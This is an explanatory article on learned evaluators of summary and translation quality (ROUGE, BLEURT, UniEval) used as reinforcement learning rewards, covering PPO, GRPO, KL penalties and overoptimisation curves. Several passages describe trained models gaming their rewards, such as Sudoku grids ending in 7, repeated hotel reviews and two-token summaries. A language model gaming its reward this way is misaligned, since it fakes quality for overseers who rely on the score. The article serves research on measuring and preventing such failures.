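# Multi-dimensional learned evaluators of text quality as reinforcement learning rewards

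## What a quality evaluator is and how its score trains a model

An evaluator is a model or procedure that takes a piece of text, usually along with the document or prompt behind it, and returns one or more numbers for its quality. Researchers first built evaluators to compare finished systems, for example by scoring the summaries that two programs wrote of the same news articles. The same scores can also be used as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making it more likely to produce ones that score well. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that both uses need a classifier that takes generated content and returns a goodness score, even though the two research communities rarely cite each other.

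A multi-dimensional evaluator gives a text a separate score for each of several named qualities, or dimensions. UniEval, released in 2022, does this for summaries, and within two years researchers were training summarisers to raise its scores.

### One summary, four scores

Suppose a local paper reports that the town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until March, and that a free shuttle bus will run in the meantime. One program produces this summary: "The council voted on Tuesday to demolish the Mill Street bridge. A free shuttle bus will run in the meantime." Another produces: "Council vote Tuesday, bridge of Mill Street it close for repairs to March. Is free shuttle bus." The first reads well and is false. The second reads badly and is true. An evaluator with a scale from 0 to 1 might score them like this (the numbers are invented):

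| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth but false | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Clumsy but true | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 |

The last column alone makes it look like a tie. The average hides the 0.20 for consistency, the only score in the first row that reflects the false claim.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual definitions of the four dimensions, along with human ratings, from 1 to 5, of summaries from 16 models on 100 news articles. Coherence is how well the summary's sentences build on one another and together form an organised account of the topic. Consistency is factual agreement with the source document. Every statement in the summary must follow from the source, so even a true claim counts against the summary if the article does not support it. Fluency is the quality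 of individual sentences in grammar, capitalisation and formatting. Relevance is the choice of content. The summary should contain the important information without padding or repetition.

An evaluator needs the source to judge a text's consistency, but not its fluency. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an evaluator that takes a source x and an output y, with or without a human-written reference, and returns a vector S = (s₁, s₂, …, s_d), with one score for each of d dimensions.

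Real summaries can score well on one dimension and badly on another. One article in the collection of Fabbri and colleagues concerned a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. A model's summary stated that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover", and three expert raters gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary repeated a word ("caught on camera camera camera") but had its facts right, and got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowd workers rated the two almost equally for consistency, giving the false summary 3.4 and the true one 3.2. Their ratings were similar across all four dimensions, possibly because an overall impression of the summary influenced each score.

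The dimensions are easier to define than to rate. Agreement among the experts was poor at first (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they rechecked disputed scores and could see one another's. Some of that gain may have come from experts moving their scores closer to their colleagues'. The multilingual study *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) kept only two of the four dimensions, coherence and consistency, because its annotators' agreement had been near zero in earlier trials.

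Evaluators also differ in what they compare a text with. A reference-based evaluator measures how close the text is to one that a person wrote for the same source. ROUGE, for decades the standard measure in summarisation, counts the word sequences that the two share. A reference-free evaluator uses only the source and the output. This is useful in training because it can score output for any document, including the many for which no one has written a summary. Gehrmann reports that reference-free scoring has improved a great deal but still trails reference-based scoring. However, human-written references can be poor. Those in the news collection scored 3.26 for coherence with the expert raters, against 4.16 for a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences, partly because the dataset's makers had strung bullet points together.

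### Rank correlation

To find out whether an evaluator is any good, researchers usually check whether it puts texts in the same order as people do. Take five summaries:

| Summary | Human rating | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.91 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 |
| C | 3 | 0.78 |
| D | 2 | 0.40 |
| E | 1 | 0.55 |

Five summaries make ten pairs. The evaluator and the humans order eight of the pairs the same way and disagree on two, B with C and D with E. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical orders would give 1, reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank. Four summaries are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4, and rho is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. The same scores yield 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the formula,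 so two published correlations are comparable only if they use the same one.

A rank correlation also depends on whether systems or single texts are being ranked. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each summarisation system's scores and then ranked the systems, which gave the simplest version of ROUGE a tau of 0.25 for coherence and 0.53 for consistency. Gehrmann notes that accuracy in ranking systems and accuracy on single texts do not always go together. Reinforcement learning depends on the second, because it works on single texts. It also uses the size of the scores, which a rank correlation ignores. If summary C had scored 0.90 instead of 0.78, neither tau nor rho would change, but a model in training would get a considerably stronger push towards texts like C.

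### From a score to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as π. In each training step, the policy receives a source x and samples a summary y from its current probabilities, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The evaluator returns a score r(x, y). The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In the next step, the updated policy samples new summaries.

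The policy receives only a score for the whole summary, without a correct version or any indication that "demolish" is the error. In the simplest algorithms, a poor score lowers the probability of every token in the summary, including the appropriate ones, so it takes many samples to single out the bad word.

Pure score-chasing has a known failure. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, they expected incoherent text unless something tied the policy to ordinary language. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from the score:

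R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy currently gives to the text, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. β sets the strength of the penalty for the difference between them. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

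Suppose the evaluator gives a summary 0.80, and the policy is now 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15, and R = 0.65. A second summary scores only 0.70, but both models are equally likely to write it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so there is no penalty, and its reward of 0.70 is higher than the first summary's. If β is 0.02 instead, the first summary has the higher reward, at 0.74. The choice of β therefore determines how much departure from the starting model a given gain in score can offset.

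*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the same formula to train summarisers of Reddit posts, with the penalty intended to keep the policy's output varied and close to the texts on which the evaluator was trained. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do et al., 2024) replaced r with UniEval's dimension scores. Because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, programs usually apply the penalty at each token and add the evaluator's score after the last one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

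Most of the updating is done with one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the advantage, which is positive if the text turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. PPO raises or lowers token probabilities accordingly, but uses clipping to remove the incentive to move any probability outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping limits a single update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting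 model, which many small updates could otherwise make very large.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value function, which is often as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of texts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. Text i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

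and every token in the text shares it. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss. If four summaries score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation about 0.14, and the advantages about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

If the four scores were instead 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the advantages would be exactly the same as before. Dividing by the spread makes a difference of 0.01 count as much as a larger one, even if the evaluator can't reliably tell such summaries apart. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) points out that a group with identical scores gives no signal. According to *OR Else* (2026), how informative the advantage is depends on group size and on how varied the scores are. An evaluator that gives nearly everything 0.95 therefore makes a poor reward under GRPO, even if it ranks systems very well.

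### Measuring and rewarding

Using an evaluator as a reward changes the texts it scores, because the policy learns from those scores, whereas a test metric has no influence on the texts it scores. Most problems with learned rewards follow from this difference, because an evaluator's correlation with human ratings holds for the kind of text on which it was measured, and training moves the policy towards other kinds.

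A metric can become unreliable when the texts it scores change, even if no model has been trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model they had trained with human feedback. They had not trained that model on ROUGE, so it had not learned to game the metric.

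Training pushes the policy toward text that the evaluator scores highly. The same team trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, an evaluator fitted to human preferences, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers judged that light training improved the summaries. Further training made them worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such reversals to the policy producing kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One partial remedy is to keep collecting human judgements on the policy's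 latest output and retrain the evaluator on them. Ziegler and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries, and 71% of the time labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed evaluator.

The policy is trained to raise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want but cannot measure at every step. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better text. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, located that point by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so four times the divergence gave twice the gain. With further divergence, the score declined.

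More preference data raises the limit, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 units of KL divergence, however many there were to begin with.

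Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the intended quality, or that damage it. Many papers use the term interchangeably with overoptimisation, but a policy can learn a trick, such as padding its summaries, while the average quality of those summaries is still rising. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

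Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is unsafe because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone (2 points against 1), while the owner would prefer the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5). An equal-weight average of four quality scores has the same weakness when readers care much more about one dimension, such as consistency, than about the others.

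This definition is strict: if policies may act at random, as language models do, a proxy passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and is therefore useless. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) therefore proposes a looser test. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward on the starting model's output. Hacking has then occurred if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the starting model did. For a summariser, this means comparing the quality of its output before and after training, using a judge other than the score it trained on.

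## Single scores as rewards, from word overlap to learned metrics (2016 to 2023)

For years, researchers trained text generators to predict the next word of a human-written text, then tested them by counting how many words and phrases their output shared with a reference. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with this approach. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that a model always continues a person's words in training but continues its own in use. If it writes "demolish" where the reference has "close", it has to go on from a sentence unlike those it learned from, and errors accumulate. The second is that the training objective grades one word at a time, although the test grades the whole text.

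They trained on the test score itself. In translation this was BLEU, which measures what share of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. In summarisation it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output. For example, the reference "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge" contains ten such pairs. An output that wrongly replaces "close" with "demolish" keeps eight of them and scores 0.8, while the correct paraphrase "Councillors agreed this week to shut Mill Street bridge" shares only "Mill Street" and "Street bridge" and scores 0.2.

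A count of shared phrases changes in jumps, so it has no gradient for ordinary training to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of a sampled text. But it can't start from a random policy, which would almost never produce a good headline when a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word headlines. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained on word prediction first, then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each text and extended it a few words at a time to the whole text.

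ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU on German-to-English translation rose from 17.7 to 20.7. But the headline model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the model trained only on word prediction and 9.3 for the one trained on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on whichever score will be used in testing. It also suggests that some of the gain was specific to the score used in training, but they reported no human ratings that could show how much.

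### Higher ROUGE, worse sentences

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a news summariser: one on word prediction, one on a ROUGE-L reward and one on a mixture of the two. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated summary and a reference summary, with gaps allowed. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

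| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE scores produced the least readable summaries, which tended to start well and then break into fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the word-prediction model's summary of the same article. The likely reason is that a stray phrase can add a match with the reference, while a missing verb barely lowers the score. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

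Keeping word prediction in the objective repaired the sentences at the cost of some ROUGE. The KL penalty later did a similar job.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argued that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric probably amplifies its flaws. Other researchers replaced the ROUGE reward with one learned from human judgments. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), three raters compared summaries of 20 articles and rated a system trained on a learned reward significantly higher than a ROUGE-trained system, even though the ROUGE-trained system had higher ROUGE scores. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the other system's. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with what Paulus and colleagues found.

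### Best-of-N as a test of a metric

Training a policy is an expensive way to find out whether a metric makes a good reward. Best-of-N selection is simpler: sample N texts from a fixed model, keep the one that the metric scores highest, and ask people whether the kept texts get better as N grows. Nothing in the model changes, but the selected texts still come from a different distribution than its ordinary output, with a KL divergence of

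KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 2048 this is about 6.6. Only the order of the scores matters, so metrics with different scales can be compared fairly.

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on Reddit summaries up to N = 2048, with ROUGE and three of their reward models as the metrics. They had fitted the reward models to pairs of summaries in which a labeler preferred one to the other, using the loss

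−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points means the model predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary; equal scores mean 50%. Minimising the loss pushes the preferred summary's score up relative to the other's.

Selection by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N than selection by any of the reward models, and its best result was substantially worse. After the peak, quality fell much faster with ROUGE than with the reward models. Even an earlier reward model, trained on about three-quarters as much data, did better than ROUGE.

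When a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model.

The learned models also had weaknesses. People edited summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made the summary longer, the human raters and the largest reward model each favoured the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the raters favoured the edited version about 76% of the time and the reward model only about 65%. Training a policy on such a score can therefore encourage overly long summaries.

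### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings are too expensive for tracing the rise and fall of quality in detail. A language model wrote pairs of answers to general instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

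Two formulas fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, they are:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β have different values in the two formulas. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

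As an example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-N peaks where the slope of the curve, 1 − 0.4d, is zero, which is at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, or an N of about 1,400, and the gold score there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. By d = 5 the gold score has fallen back to zero, the same as with no selection.

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope is 0.6 − 0.4 log d, which is zero when log d = 1.5. The gold score therefore peaks at about 1.8, where d ≈ 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. It returns to zero at a KL divergence of about 148. In general, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so it is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 106 and raises the best gold score to about 3.1.

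This matters because a better reward model improves β. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons changed nothing, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal.

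Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For the gold score to fall rather than level off, the policy has to reach unfamiliar text on which the proxy fails. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would only make the gain smaller than it looks. If the proxy's score is the true score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for good text and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. When the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, half of any rise in the proxy score is real,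 so the gold score keeps rising.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions, and the answers the proxy selects for a single question can be odd. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Out of a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

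Gao and colleagues also found that the widely used KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy had at a given KL divergence. The penalty only limited how far the policy diverged, much as ending training early would have. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

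Their formula also predicts how much retraining the reward model along the way would help. If training covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score should be βd log k higher than with a single reward model. In the example above, four stages would add about 2.5 to the peak score of 1.8. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

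In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds of this, again with a gold model in place of people. After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even in that range. The improvement shrank after the third round, however, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant.

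The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after overoptimising. Restarting the policy does not fit the formula well, because the formula assumes each stage continues from the last. Wolf and colleagues used small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

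### Three ways a score comes to reward bad text

The curves show how far a score can be trusted, but not why it goes wrong. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguished three causes: systematic mistakes in the human labels, accidental patterns in correctly labelled data, and kinds of text missing from the data.

Pang and colleagues demonstrated the effect of labelling errors with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy saw the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid. They trained this classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Among the grids labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid ones that all ended in 7. No other grid in the set ended in 7.

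The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it also accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. Soon after reinforcement learning began, the policy was exploiting this error. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. Mislabelling one grid in 2,000 had ruined the classifier as a reward, but it did little harm to imitation. A model trained to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

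This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Experts had marked errors word by word in a collection of Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") happened to fall in passages without errors. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model on a reward learned from these marks, and soon more than three-quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the word "conduct" had a similar advantage, and the model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead a model to others that are harder to spot.

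The remaining cause, text unlike the training data, is called covariate shift. One summariser was trained to write summaries faithful to every article in a group, with a faithfulness classifier as its reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After training on this reward, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer, so they contained next to nothing that could be false.

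These experiments show that reward gaming can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The models were small, and for the Sudoku runs Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which made gaming more likely. Still, the Sudoku result casts doubt on the practice of vetting a reward by its accuracy on held-out data, because the policy may end up producing exactly the 0.7% of cases that a classifier gets wrong.

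### BLEURT's universal translations

Metrics such as BLEURT were meant to improve on word counting. BLEURT is a neural network, fitted to human ratings of translations, that compares a translation's meaning with that of a reference. According to Gehrmann, such measures of meaning led to much less reward hacking than word overlap had. But when Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator with BLEURT as the reward, its test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 while its translations of long sentences grew more and more repetitive. BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations no lower than normal ones, and its training data contained very few such repetitive examples.

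*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more dramatic failure. The researchers trained translation models for six language directions on one metric at a time and tracked how the other metrics changed. They used minimum risk training, which generates 12 candidate translations of each sentence and shifts probability towards those the metric scores well.

Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its BLEU score to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff instead of a translation. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, not with the source, but the reference should have been enough to show that these outputs were wrong. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123"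 and 0.90 against the reference "a".

Hotel reviews were common in the English-German training corpus, which explains why the model could easily produce them. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT scored them well because its training data had a similar bias. Another metric, BARTScore, measures quality by the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so predictable text scores well. A German-to-English translator trained with BARTScore as its reward repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

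The other metrics worked better as rewards. Training on BERTScore, which matches words in the translation and the reference by meaning, left the remaining scores stable. COMET and UniTE, two other metrics fitted to human ratings, improved together. Training on them lowered BLEU by 15% to 39% from English to German, though this might only mean that the model chose different words from the reference. BLEURT caused no collapse when the model translated into English, so a metric that is safe in one language may not be safe in another.

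Yan and colleagues tried two fixes on the English-German model. Mixing word prediction back into the objective, at 40% to 60% of the total weight, prevented the collapse and still improved scores on the learned metrics. Paulus and colleagues had used much the same fix for ROUGE. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET also worked. With COMET, the COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%, and the repeated hotel reviews disappeared.

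The evidence for both fixes comes from other automatic metrics, with no human raters. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share. Such a flaw is a real possibility, because scores from metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together.

### The case for separate scores

A second score would have exposed several of these failures. The two-token summaries were faithful, but any measure of relevance would have given them a low score. A measure of readability would also have given the ROUGE-trained summaries a low score. Paulus and colleagues needed human raters to notice that these summaries were less readable, because their automatic scores measured only overlap.

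It is also unclear which qualities a single score rewards. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarization policy on overall preference, then asked labelers to rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately from 1 to 7. The policy had improved on all three, but most on coverage, which is how much important information a summary includes. Coverage ratings also correlated strongly with ratings of overall quality. The preference score seems to have given coverage a large weight that nobody chose.

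Some researchers had already started to divide the reward into separate scores. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined a version of ROUGE that weights phrases by importance with an entailment score, which measures whether one text follows logically from another. In a comparison on 100 samples, raters found the summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system. Training on plain ROUGE and entailment together even produced higher ROUGE scores than training on ROUGE alone.

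Separate scores do not remove the causes of reward gaming that Pang and colleagues identified, because each score is still learned from labelled examples and can reward an irrelevant feature, as with the grids ending in 7. But to game the reward, a policy would need to produce text that scores well on every dimension without being good, and researchers could see during training whether one score was falling while the others rose.

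## UniEval: one model that scores several dimensions (2022)

In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced UniEval, a single language model that scores summaries on four dimensions by answering a different yes/no question for each. Previously, this usually required a separate evaluator for each dimension, and some dimensions had no standard evaluator. Collecting enough human ratings for training was too expensive, so the team trained the model to tell good summaries from ones they had damaged on purpose.

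### A yes/no question for each dimension

The underlying model is T5-large, which takes one text as input and generates another. To score coherence, a program gives T5 the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", followed by the summary and the article. T5 then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer. UniEval uses only two of these probabilities. The score for dimension i is

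s_i = P(Yes | x, y, c, q_i) / [P(Yes | x, y, c, q_i) + P(No | x, y, c, q_i)]

where x is the generated text, y a human-written reference, c the context (for a summary, the article) and q_i the question. Each dimension uses only some of these inputs:

| Dimension | Question | Text that follows the question |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Is this a coherent summary to the document? | Whole summary, article |
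| Consistency | Is this claim consistent with the document? | One sentence of the summary, article |
| Fluency | Is this a fluent paragraph? | One sentence of the summary |
| Relevance | Is this summary relevant to the reference? | Whole summary, reference summary |

For the false claim that the council voted to demolish the Mill Street bridge, T5 might give "Yes" a probability of 0.09, "No" 0.81, and all other tokens together 0.10. The claim's consistency score would then be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.10. For the true sentence about the shuttle bus, "Yes" might get 0.72 and "No" 0.08, which gives a score of 0.90. UniEval averages the two scores, so the summary would get 0.50 for consistency.

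The other tokens cancel out of the formula, leaving s = σ(z_Yes − z_No), where z_Yes and z_No are the raw scores that T5 converts into probabilities and σ is the same function as in the loss for reward models. If z_Yes is 2 higher than z_No, s is 0.88.

The code that Zhong (2022) released includes an example. In the source text, Peter and Elizabeth take a taxi to a party, where Elizabeth collapses and goes to hospital. The summary is "Peter and Elizabeth attend party city. Elizabeth rushed hospital." It scores 0.95 for coherence, 0.88 for consistency, 0.43 for fluency and 0.64 for relevance. The default overall score is the unweighted average of these four scores, 0.72, but users can combine them differently.

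Only relevance requires a reference summary, so UniEval is reference-free on the other three dimensions.

### The Harry Kane summary

Zhong and colleagues illustrated the method with a summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane. The summary begins with Kane's nomination for two awards, continues "The Spurs striker has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday", and ends with his appearance in a new animation. The sentences are grammatical but don't form a coherent account.

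| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| UniEval | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Two single-dimension evaluators | none | 0.87 | none | 0.74 |

On the original five-point scale, the experts had given the summary the lowest possible rating for coherence and the highest for fluency. UniEval's scores were close to theirs on both. The summary scored 0.44 on ROUGE-1, 0.25 on ROUGE-2 and 0.42 on ROUGE-L. These scores are respectable, given that the ROUGE-trained news summariser of Paulus and colleagues averaged 0.41 on ROUGE-1, but they don't show which qualities the summary has and which it lacks.

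The single-dimension evaluators come from *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021), which evaluates text by measuring how well the information in one text aligns with that in another. Here they gave a poor summary high scores on both dimensions they cover.

BARTScore, from Yuan and Neubig (2021), can produce several scores with one model, but they do not correspond to named qualities. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives its formula as the average log-probability per token. In the notation used here, for a text x of N tokens and a reference or source r, it is

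BARTScore = (1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t, r)

For the Kane summary, BARTScore was −5.45 in one direction between summary and reference and −4.93 in the other. The first score means the typical token had a probability of about 0.4%, but it is hard to know whether that is good, or what is wrong with the text. When Zhong and colleagues compared UniEval with BARTScore, they had to use the same BARTScore, the probability of the summary given the article, for coherence, consistency and fluency, so it couldn't rate a summary as fluent but false.

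The Kane summary is a single example that UniEval's developers chose. UniEval also did better than BARTScore in their broader tests, but it agreed only moderately with the experts.

### Practice on other yes/no questions

Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval in two stages. They first trained T5 on 185,523 yes/no questions, which they call the intermediate tasks. Most of the questions came from datasets made for other purposes.

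Almost half of the questions, 85,801, involve comparing two texts. Most of these are natural language inference, which means deciding whether a claim follows from a passage. For instance, the passage reports a shooting of two men aged 28 and 39, the claim is that the victims were teenagers, and the correct answer is "No". The rest involve deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing.

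In another 60,000 questions, T5 receives a sentence and a news article and has to decide whether the sentence is the article's first. The wrong sentences are the openings of other articles. Zhong and colleagues devised this task because the first sentences of a news story tend to contain its main points, so the task should teach T5 both how sentences fit together and how to tell what a story is about.

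General reading questions, such as whether confectionery sugar is the same as powdered sugar, account for 30,128 examples. The remaining 9,594 are questions about whether a sentence is acceptable English. About half of all the correct answers are "Yes".

T5's training made two passes over this material with ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct answer. Both stages together took five hours on two graphics cards, so rebuilding UniEval requires little compute by the standards of language-model training.

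### Summaries damaged on purpose

In the second stage, the researchers trained T5 on 30,000 examples for each dimension, half of them good and half damaged. They built the examples from CNN and Daily Mail news stories and wrote rules for each dimension to turn a good summary into a bad one. Suppose the good summary is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge until March. A free shuttle bus will run in the meantime."

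For coherence, a program finds a similar article with BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. It then replaces one sentence of the summary with one from that article's summary. For example, it might replace the sentence about the shuttle bus with one about a bridge in another town. Because the articles are similar, T5 can't detect the replacement just from a change of subject.

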